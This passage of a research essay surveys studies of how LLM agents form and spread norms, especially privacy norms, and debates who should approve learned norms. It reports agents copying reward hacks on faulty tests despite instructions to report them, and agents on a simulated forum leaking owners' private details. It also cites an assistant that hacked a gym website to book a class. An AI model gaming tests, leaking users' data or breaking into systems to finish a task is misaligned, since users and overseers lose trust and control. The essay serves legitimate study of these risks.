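The system treats each item as a point whose coordinates are the relationship between the people involved and four scores from 0 to 100 for how strongly the item belongs to categories such as holiday or work. The k-means algorithm then sorts the points into k clusters, assigning each point to the cluster with the nearest average. If a large enough majority of the decisions in a cluster were the same, that cluster becomes a norm, such as "colleagues don't share holiday photos". The system sets those items aside, increases k by one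 and sorts the rest again, until every cluster either has a norm or is too small to divide. For a new photo, the agents apply the norm of the most similar cluster, or vote if that cluster has none.

The simulation had 100 agents and 10,000 items, each concerning two to five agents. Norms settled almost half of the decisions when a quarter of the agents had the same preferences, and more than 90% when half of them did.

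These figures measure how many votes the system avoided, not how often it followed a norm and posted a photo that someone in it would have wanted to keep private. Ulusoy and Yolum also decided that social norms override personal ones, so the system can post a photo with alcohol without a vote, even if someone in it objects to such photos. The method could in principle protect a cautious minority if friends had often deferred to them in the past. But the simulated agents settled disputes by majority vote, so the system had few such decisions to learn from.

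### Agents that campaign

Agents built on language models can argue for a norm in words. In *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies*, Ren, Cui and colleagues (2024) put ten such agents, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in a simulated café. Three were "norm entrepreneurs", which try to change how others behave. In the researchers' architecture, CRSEC, each entrepreneur first writes five personal norms and scores their importance. An agent that sees another break one of its norms can start a conversation about the violation. The listener extracts a norm from the conversation, checks that the norm is new and consistent with those it already has, and then considers it when planning its day. Agents can also pick up norms by reflecting on what they observe.

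One agent, a poet called Carlos, smokes in the café. When a pregnant customer objects, he apologises and puts out his cigarette, but lights another 12 minutes later. An entrepreneur then tells him that the café forbids smoking, and he adopts the norm. The next day he reminds another smoker of it. In all five runs, every agent had accepted and followed "no smoking indoors" and "be quiet in public" by the end of the second simulated day.

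Those two norms came from the researchers, who described all three entrepreneurs as opponents of indoor smoking and noise. The prompt for writing norms also used a ban on indoor smoking as its example, with an importance of 100. The experiment therefore shows how a norm can spread but gives little evidence about how one originates.

The result on tipping is more informative. Five agents started out in favour of tipping and five against, but two of the three entrepreneurs were in favour, and tipping became the norm in every run. Something similar could happen with privacy. If a marketplace's own agents kept telling sellers' agents that serious sellers share their phone numbers, sharing them might become the custom even if half of those agents opposed it at first.

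### Conventions without campaigners

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied agents that couldn't persuade each other. In their game, a program randomly pairs agents from a population of 24, and each agent picks one of ten letters. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points, and if not, both lose 50. Each agent sees only its own last five turns and doesn't know that it belongs to a group. With all four models they tested, the whole population settled on one letter, usually within 15 rounds.

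Populations also developed preferences that their members lacked. On its first turn, Llama 3.1 70B chose the letters Q and M about equally often. But an agent that had played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, went back to M 85% of the time. An agent that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Over many meetings, this difference added up and made M the more likely convention.

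Once a population had settled on one letter, Ashery and colleagues added agents that always played the other. Experiments with people suggest that about 25% of a group must do this to overturn a convention. Among the models, the share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. The 2% was a single agent in a population of 48.

Some critics suspect that models only reproduce what they have read about such games. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) responds to a related criticism, that the convergence is trivial, by citing the group preferences and the tipping points.

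Two lessons from the café and the letter game probably apply to privacy, though neither is about it. Testing one agent alone may not reveal what a thousand of them will do together, and a few persistent agents can change what the rest do. But nobody outside the letter game cares which letter the agents settle on, whereas a disclosure affects its subject, who usually isn't one of the agents. Two agents can therefore agree with each other in a way that harms that person.

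### A social network for agents

*Got a Secret?* is the largest study of how privacy behaviour develops among agents. It simulated a site like Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents that grew to over two million accounts in early 2026. Each of the 2,533 agents had a personality taken from a real Moltbook post and an invented human owner with about 97 private details about health, money, work and similar subjects. The agents ran on GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. Over 25 simulated days, they wrote 111,209 posts and replies in 124 communities, with no script and no attacker.

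About 2,500 of those messages leaked something about an owner, most often general identity, followed by employment, schedules and mental health. A reply disclosed private information 12.8% of the time when the previous reply had done so, compared with 1.6% when it had not. *Got a Secret?* describes this as social contagion.

Contagion isn't the only possible explanation. Leak rates ranged from under 2% in communities about technical matters to over 16% in the one for introductions, where members are expected to talk about themselves. Suppose that agents never influence one another, that 10% of replies are in threads where 16% of replies leak, and that the other 90% are in threads where only 0.22% do. The overall leak rate is then

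0.1 × 0.16 + 0.9 × 0.0022 ≈ 1.8%

which is the rate in the simulation. A leaking reply is now a sign that the thread is one of the leaky ones, so the chance that the next reply leaks too is

(0.1 × 0.16² + 0.9 × 0.0022²) / 0.018 ≈ 14%

and after a clean reply it is 1.6%. These invented proportions reproduce the published result almost exactly without any contagion. Agents may well influence one another, but a convincing test would have to compare replies within the same community.

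The study can also miscount leaks because its judge, GPT-5 nano, receives each message with the owner's profile but without the rest of the thread. The judge therefore lacks facts that contextual integrity depends on, such as whether someone had asked for the information or whether the forum already knew it. For this reason, the study treats its counts as an upper bound. But the judge can also miss leaks. If one agent writes that its owner has diabetes and another replies "mine too", the reply discloses an illness that can't be detected from the reply alone.

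### Do privacy instructions survive the crowd?

In the study's controlled test, the researchers froze the forum and let one agent at a time browse and post on it. They tested seven models with ten new owners, and in half of the runs they told the agent not to disclose private information. They planted posts in which other agents chatted about their owners' private details, and gave these posts more upvotes than anything else in the community. The runs ranged from no planted posts at all to one in every community. Each model completed 1,000 runs.

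| Model | Leaking messages without the instruction | With the instruction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,296 | 482 | −79% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,889 | 2,194 | −24% |
| GPT-4o | 2,624 | 2,102 | −20% |

According to the project page for *Got a Secret?*, only GPT-5 improved greatly with the instruction, while the other four models (GPT-5 nano, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro) all still produced thousands of leaking messages. The instruction states a human standard plainly, and most of these models followed it only some of the time.

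The counts combine all levels of planted posts, so they measure how much a model leaks on such a forum but not how much the planted posts contributed. A model that writes more also has more chances to leak. Longer runs generally had higher leak rates, and several models reached 50% to 60% by 50 tool calls.

The study also compares an average leak rate of 45.3% on the forum with 19.95% for OpenAI models on CIMemories, an earlier test of single replies. The tests differ in their tasks as well as their social settings, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of interacting with other agents.

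### What copying looks like in a controlled experiment

A study of cheating gives better evidence that agents influence one another, because it kept the task the same and varied what the agents saw. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code failed it. Vaid instructed them not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to stop and report any task they couldn't complete.

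When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, but the effect appeared in every OpenAI model tested. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

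Disapproval deterred some agents, but many still cheated. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

Warnings from honest teammates worked much better, as long as nobody had approved the cheat. After a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82% cheated when the record listed it as accepted. In teams with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they got no warning, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two.

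Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Vaid offers two explanations for why agents copy cheats. They may take an accepted cheat as permission, or they may use it because it gives them working code when their honest attempts keep failing. Only the permission effect should matter much for privacy, because an agent doesn't need an example to know how to reveal an address. Leaks may therefore spread less readily than cheats. But Vaid's agents had an explicit rule against cheating, while agents on a forum often have no rule about the details they share, which could make leaks spread more readily.

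### Why common isn't the same as appropriate

Psychologists distinguish descriptive norms, which concern what people usually do, from injunctive norms, which concern what people ought to do. Privacy norms are mostly injunctive. An agent that learns by imitation gets evidence only of what others usually do, and has to assume that this is also what they ought to do.

For privacy, even the descriptive evidence is skewed, because agents can see what others disclose but usually can't see what they keep private. Suppose 100 agents on a forum know that their owners are ill. If ten post about it and 90 keep quiet, a newcomer sees only the ten posts and could easily conclude that sharing is normal, even though nine in ten agents chose not to share. Vaid's agents, by contrast, saw honest work in the record as well as cheating.

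Sanctions add evidence about what others disapprove of, but what agents learn from them depends on who imposes them. In Poros, the neighbours who suffer the noise also react to it. On the simulated forum, other agents vote on posts and can reward disclosure with upvotes, while the owners whose secrets get out never appear. Sanctions can teach a privacy norm only if the people it protects, or agents that represent them, have some way to object.

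An agent can learn more from a sanction that comes with a reason. If a buyer's agent passes on a seller's address and gets a complaint without a reason, it can't tell whether the mistake was the address, the recipient or the timing. If the complaint includes "You hadn't agreed on a pickup yet," the agent can identify the transmission principle and use it to judge other cases, including some that nobody has complained about.

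*Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs* (Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield, 2024) proposes building agents that learn this way. An agent would notice when someone tells it off, work out which norm it broke, and save that norm in memory. Savarimuthu and colleagues prefer this to fine-tuning, which fixes a set of norms that may later change. They also note that earlier simulations treated a sanction as a mere signal and didn't explain why anyone would impose it, whereas an agent built on a language model could ask for the reason. The paper doesn't test the proposal.

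### Are these regularities norms?

Agents can behave alike without having a norm. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, propose three tests that look only at behaviour, so that researchers needn't first settle whether a language model has anything like human motives:

- **Regularity:** does behaviour become more uniform across the group?
- **Social maintenance:** does the pattern depend, or did it once depend, on members rewarding or punishing one another? Animals that all drink at the only water hole have no norm about it.
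- **Multiple equilibria:** could a similar group have settled on something else, as countries did with the side of the road to drive on?

Anagnou and Salge judge that the letter game passes, though only weakly on the last test because some letters win so often. They also describe a 2026 follow-up in which Flint and colleagues found that groups above a certain size always settle on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand simulated ones, depending on the model and the words. Above that size, the shared word no longer counts as a norm, because the models' built-in preferences and the structure of the game determine the outcome.

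The table applies the same tests to the other studies' published results.

| Study | Does behaviour converge? | Do agents' reactions maintain it? | Do similar groups end up differently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poros | Largely | Yes, through sanctions | Not tested |
| Ulusoy and Yolum | Yes, if enough agents start out alike | No, the system extracts and stores the norms | Not tested |
| CRSEC | Yes | Probably, since agents reprimand one another | No, the same main norms won in all five runs |
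| *Got a Secret?* | Only within some communities | Not tested | Not tested, with one unscripted run |

On this evidence, nobody has yet shown that agents built on language models have formed a privacy norm of their own. The frozen forum in *Got a Secret?* is a particularly poor candidate because the other agents there are only text and can't react. Anagnou and Salge discuss a similar experiment, in which models gave up correct answers after reading that everyone else had answered differently. They call this an "emulated regularity", meaning that the model reproduces a human habit from its training data even though no one in its present group has enforced it. An agent that responds to someone else's secret by sharing one may be doing the same.

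The letter game is limited in a different way, because the researchers used points to tell the agents what to care about. A deployed agent might have to get its owner a good deal while being helpful to the other side, with no score for either. Anagnou and Salge argue that we know very little about what models treat as at stake in such situations, and so can't predict which norms the models would form.

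Their tests suggest how to study privacy norms directly. Researchers could run the same marketplace many times with live agents, let the owners' representatives object to disclosures, and see whether different markets settle on different customs. They could then remove the objections and check whether the customs last. A custom that lasted would be a real norm among agents, though the agents' owners might still have good reason to reject it. Anagnou and Salge add that researchers should measure what agents do, not what they say, because an agent may apologise and promise to change without changing, as Carlos did when he lit his second cigarette.

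## Who decides whether a learned norm is right?

Agents could settle on a stable custom that their owners would reject, so someone has to judge whether a learned norm is right. Whoever does this needs a way to test norms for cases that nobody has labelled, and the authority to decide when people disagree.

### Scoring without labels

Benchmarks measure how closely an agent agrees with labels that people have already given. Suppose a test contains 100 information flows, 20 of them labelled as violations. Another five would upset the people concerned, but the annotators missed them. Agent A flags only the 20 labelled violations, while agent B also flags the other five. Precision, the share of an agent's flags that match a label, is 20/20 = 100% for A and 20/25 = 80% for B. B is the better agent but gets the lower score, and training on this score would teach it to ignore the extra five.

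People can reread the disputed cases, as Franchi and colleagues did, but readers disagree too, as PrivacyAlign's annotators did.

Researchers can also run a new survey. *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report*, edited by Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider (2026), describes a survey, presented by Alexis Shore Ingber and Nazanin Andalibi, that asked 598 people about data that AI systems infer or predict about them. Respondents found it more acceptable to share outputs about their present or near future than predictions about their distant future. None of the five parameters of contextual integrity covers distance in time, so a test built only from those parameters could have missed this.

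A survey works only if someone already knows which information flow to ask about. The answers can also be hard to interpret while a norm is still forming. In the discussion that Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider summarise, participants noted that it is hard to tell at that stage whether contextual integrity describes the norms or prescribes what they should be.

### Predicting how people react

Another approach is to test an agent against reactions that people posted for their own reasons. *PrivacyReasoner* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Apple's plan to scan for child sexual abuse material. Apple had designed the feature with privacy in mind, but people feared it would normalize surveillance, and the backlash led Apple to suspend it. An agent that predicted such reactions could warn a company before it released a product.

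PrivacyReasoner predicts what particular users of Hacker News, a technology forum, will write about a privacy story. A language model summarises a user's privacy experiences, awareness, personality, demographics and cultural background from their past comments. Given a new post, the model selects the relevant parts of that summary and writes a predicted comment. GPT-4o then sorts the real and predicted comments into 14 kinds of concern, such as "invasive monitoring" and "data commodification", and the researchers compare the results.

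The table shows macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the 14 concerns so that rare concerns count as much as common ones.

| What the model used | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The post alone | 0.335 |
| The post and one of five general privacy personas | 0.403 |
| The post and the user's most similar past comments | 0.449 |
| PrivacyReasoner | 0.473 |

Tu and colleagues report a 41% improvement over the model that saw only the post. The gain over retrieving similar comments was 0.024. When the system learned about users only from their comments on AI, it still scored 0.410 on stories about e-commerce and 0.407 on stories about health care. GPT-4o's sorting seems reliable, since its agreement with human annotators (kappa) was 0.81 on a sample of 100 comments.

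This method avoids asking annotators whether a flow is appropriate, but it still depends on 14 categories that people wrote. If a story provokes a new kind of objection, GPT-4o has to fit it into an existing category or leave it out. The discussions are also public, so a model may have been trained on the reactions it is supposed to predict. Even perfect predictions would show only what Hacker News users object to, which can leave out harms to people who don't post there and include complaints that are popular but mistaken.

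### Do human reviewers catch leaks?

If no automatic score is good enough, people could review what agents do. *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (Zhang, Guo and Li, 2024) tested how well 300 US adults do this. Each participant got one of six PrivacyLens scenarios, such as a therapist posting on Facebook about a patient's recovery. Participants wrote their own message, read an agent's version, and chose the one they preferred or said that both were good.

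The researchers didn't mention privacy until participants had made their choices. They then listed the sensitive items in the agent's message and asked how harmful it would be to reveal each one. They used these ratings to measure harmful disclosure, comparing each person's choice with that person's own later opinion.

The rate of harmful disclosure was 15.7% in people's own drafts. It would rise to 38.4% if everyone who preferred the agent's message sent it, and to 55.0% if those who liked both messages also sent the agent's. These two groups made up 48.0% of participants. Only 28.3% chose their own, safer draft and gave privacy as a reason. Others who chose their own draft mostly did so for unrelated reasons, such as its more personal tone.

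Zhang and colleagues chose agent messages that contained every listed sensitive item, so 55.0% isn't an estimate of how often people approve leaks in daily life. Participants weren't told to look for leaks, and reviewers who are told to might do better. But ordinary users aren't told to either, and Staab and colleagues found that leaks rarely look like failed tasks.

### Harms recognised after training

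The most direct test of whether a model can extend norms would use harms that people recognised only after its training data ended. Researchers would collect practices that people rarely objected to before the cutoff but later condemned. They would pair each with an equally new practice that people came to accept, and describe both to the model without the later reactions. A model that flagged 14 of 20 condemned practices would have shown some foresight if it flagged only 4 of the 20 accepted ones, but just a tendency to flag new practices if it flagged 14 of them.

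Nobody appears to have run this test, and the usual benchmarks are too old to stand in for it.

The test would also have limits. A few people usually complain about a practice long before most people notice it, so the model may have learned the objection from them. More fundamentally, the test could include only harms that people had already recognised. It could show that a model was ahead of public opinion at the cutoff date, but not that it had found a harm people still overlook.

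### Arguments for letting agents extend norms

Even with a good test, someone would have to decide which norms agents may act on. One argument for leaving more of that decision to agents is that law changes slowly. Gardhouse and colleagues showed how poorly the EU's AI Act fits agents, and lists of sensitive data fit them poorly too. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), the July report of a workshop with 30 experts in Valencia, describes an assistant that schedules deliveries for a pet owner, which someone could use to infer when the home is empty. An agent could respond to such a risk long before a legislature did. But slow lawmaking also gives people time to object, whereas a model update can change a norm for millions of users overnight without debate.

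A second argument is that there are too many cases for people to review. Tsai and Bagdasarian write that handwritten policies and user confirmations were good enough when computer systems had limited agency in limited contexts, but that agents are no longer limited in this way. Jenkins and colleagues expect that asking for consent to every decision would fail as cookie banners did, because people would get used to clicking "yes". They suggest fixed checks on the most sensitive actions, and otherwise asking only when the agent departs from what the user expects. This would mean fewer questions, but the agent would still need to know what the user expects, and the workshop did not settle when it should ask.

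A third argument comes from the study by Zhang and colleagues, which found that people often miss leaks they would consider harmful. An agent that learned from those people's choices would learn their oversights too. But the participants rated the disclosures as harmful once they saw the items one by one, so a better form of review might fix much of the problem.

### Arguments against

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object to treating whatever is legal or customary as appropriate. Agents can copy one another's disclosures, which could spread a bad custom. People can also appear to accept a practice because they have no choice. In a study summarised by Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, Jake Chanenson and Marshini Chetty interviewed 19 high-school students about the software their schools use. Most were comfortable sharing academic data, but about half were uneasy about tools that monitor their devices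 and behaviour. Many schools make such software mandatory, so an agent that observed only what the students used could mistake compliance for approval.

An agent could learn from complaints as well as behaviour, which would help where people feel free to complain. But students who can't refuse the software may also think complaining is pointless, so somebody would have to ask them directly.

People also disagree about what is appropriate. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider describe a survey of 500 people in which judgements of 96 scenarios involving language models varied substantially between individuals and contexts. Jenkins and colleagues add that an agent may work across countries with conflicting ideas of fairness and acceptable risk. Ganesh and colleagues reviewed 31 papers on protecting what people type into language models, and over three quarters proposed a framework for all uses. They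 warn that claiming to protect everyone with one framework gives users a false sense of security.

Disagreement is a problem for human-written rules too. A learning system could in principle hold different norms for different communities, but it would need more personal data to know which norms apply, and Jenkins and colleagues note that collecting such data is itself a privacy risk. Separate norms also don't determine what the system should do when a buyer and a seller come from communities with different expectations.

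A developer's commercial interests can shape what an agent learns. At the June meeting, Noah Apthorpe described "context gaming", in which a company shapes users' expectations until a questionable flow seems acceptable. The company might use dark patterns, designs that steer people towards a choice. If Meta trained an agent on how often sellers tap "always allow", the agent might conclude that sellers don't mind strangers having their addresses, even if most, like Matt Robb, expected to confirm each sale. *Tech Companies Are Trying to Shift the Entire Concept of Privacy (Again)* (Klosowski, 2026), an article for the digital-rights group EFF, makes a related accusation and adds that one person's privacy choices now affect more of the people around them.

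Apthorpe proposes judging a practice by data minimisation as well as contextual integrity. To pass both tests, a company would have to both manipulate people's expectations and stretch its stated purpose. The conflict of interest would remain. Developers can also write self-serving rules by hand, although outsiders can read and challenge those rules.

The last objection is that nobody clearly answers for a rule that exists only in a model's weights. The GDPR requires organisations that control personal data to show that they comply with the law. But as Jenkins and colleagues explain, an agent may combine a model, a framework, plug-ins and other agents from different suppliers, which makes it hard to tell who controlled a decision. They argue that whoever oversees an agent needs the power to intervene, enough information about the situation, the authority to act, and procedures for appeals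 and repairs, so having a person nominally "in the loop" isn't enough.

Agents could keep records of what they did and why, and flag doubtful actions to the people affected. Jenkins and colleagues see promise in this, but note that an explanation is useful only if it matches what the system did, and that detailed records can themselves violate privacy. A medical agent's log, for example, may contain intimate facts about patients. The researchers suggest giving each investigator access only to the records needed for a particular question.

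### Who should have the final say?

For Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, finding that a flow breaks a norm is only the descriptive half of the analysis. The decision heuristic also calls for an ethical judgement, and they think a "rote use" of the theory isn't enough. Ganesh and colleagues similarly call contextual integrity a "social theory of privacy". If these researchers are right, an algorithm can't apply the whole theory by itself. It could estimate what people expect, and even draft an argument about fairness, but this wouldn't give it the standing to decide for a community.

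The experts at the Valencia workshop disagreed about the theory. Some wanted to discard it because the settings in which agents interact don't yet have clear norms. Others thought its central idea was sound but needed new methods. Jenkins and colleagues report both views without choosing between them. They say agents should make explicit which idea of fairness they apply, who has the authority to define it, and how people can challenge it. They are asking for a procedure but don't name a body that should run it.

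In October 2026, Google Research's *Open and Emergent Problems in Agentic Privacy and Security* argued that agents must understand contextual norms and act within them. It introduced a workshop report with 66 authors, including Nissenbaum. According to a Korean summary by Park (2026), *Google이 공개한 AI 에이전트 프라이버시와 보안의 51가지 이슈에 대한 워크숍 보고서*, the report lists 51 open problems. Its main design is a "contextual policy engine", a check that runs before each action and allows it, refuses it or refers it to the user.

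In one of the report's examples, from August 2026, an AI assistant in Australia hacked a gym's website to book its user an exercise class. Park explains that the agent was faithfully trying to carry out the request but broke a social norm that should have taken priority. A policy engine could have stopped it only if the engine already contained that norm. The design therefore includes a place for norms but doesn't specify who supplies them.

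A version of this design is already in commercial use. UMass' *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise* reports that Google's platform for business agents now uses the approach behind Conseca. It compares each proposed tool call with the user's intent and with plain-language rules, which people can at least read and dispute.

### Agents propose, people ratify

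One compromise is for agents to propose norms and for people to approve them before they take effect. Tsai and Bagdasarian designed Conseca's policies to be "human-verifiable", and Thornton and colleagues suggested a similar approach for describing documents.

For the door camera, an agent might collect several requests from delivery robots and propose this norm: "Send a photo of the step if the seller has agreed to the pickup, but don't send live video." The reviewers would see the requests behind the proposal, whom it would affect, and the best arguments against it. They could accept, change or reject the norm, and an ordinary program would enforce any norm they approved.

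Reviewing norms should take much less time than reviewing every disclosure. Suppose 1,000 people have agents that each make 50 disclosures a day. At 30 seconds each, reviewing all 50,000 disclosures would take about 417 hours, or a full workday for 52 people. If existing norms cover 99% of the disclosures and agents group the remaining 500 into 25 proposed norms, one person spending 15 minutes on each could review them all in just over six hours. These numbers are invented, and a contested norm could take months to review.

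While the reviewers deliberate, the agents must either hold the 500 disclosures or let them through. If people would object to 100 of them, holding everything wrongly blocks 400 flows, and letting everything through allows 100 violations. To choose, let p be the chance that people would object to a flow, H the harm of wrongly allowing it and B the cost of wrongly blocking it. Holding the flow is better when

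pH > (1 − p)B, or equivalently p > B / (B + H)

Here p is 100/500 = 0.2. If a violation is nine times as bad as a blocked flow, the threshold is 1/10, so the agents should hold the disclosures. If it is only twice as bad, the threshold is 1/3, so the agents should allow the disclosures. The formula doesn't determine how much worse a violation is. A neighbour filmed by the camera would probably give a higher figure than a buyer waiting for a keyboard.

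Poor drafts would lead to more wrongly blocked flows, as overcautious labels did in the clinic Thornton and colleagues invented. Unless reviewers caught these mistakes before the policy took effect, staff would have to wait for corrections.

It also matters who approves a norm. A seller can approve a rule about their own address but can't consent for the neighbours. Jenkins and colleagues say that agents acting for several people will need ways to negotiate group consent, but they leave open whose consent should count when bystanders are affected. Many of the projects Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider describe use collective rather than individual decisions. For second-hand trade, a marketplace could convene a panel of buyers, sellers and local residents. This would be slower than asking the seller, but it could represent the people the camera records.

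Ratification could easily become a formality, because the agent chooses which norms to propose and how to describe them. Jenkins and colleagues warn that a confident account from an agent encourages people to trust it too much. An organisation could measure this by adding norms it knows are bad to the proposals and counting how many the reviewers approve. It could also list each proposed norm's sender, recipient, subject, information and conditions separately, much as Zhang and colleagues did when they asked participants to rate the harm.

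People would still need to search for harms, because reviewers can't ratify a norm that no agent proposes. If an assistant never notices that a remembered illness lowered the price of its user's keyboard, it won't draft a rule about this. Approved norms also need follow-up, since an agent's behaviour can change when a developer updates it or connects it to new tools. Jenkins and colleagues therefore want to know in advance who will watch for such changes, who can suspend or revoke an approval, and what evidence would justify renewing it.
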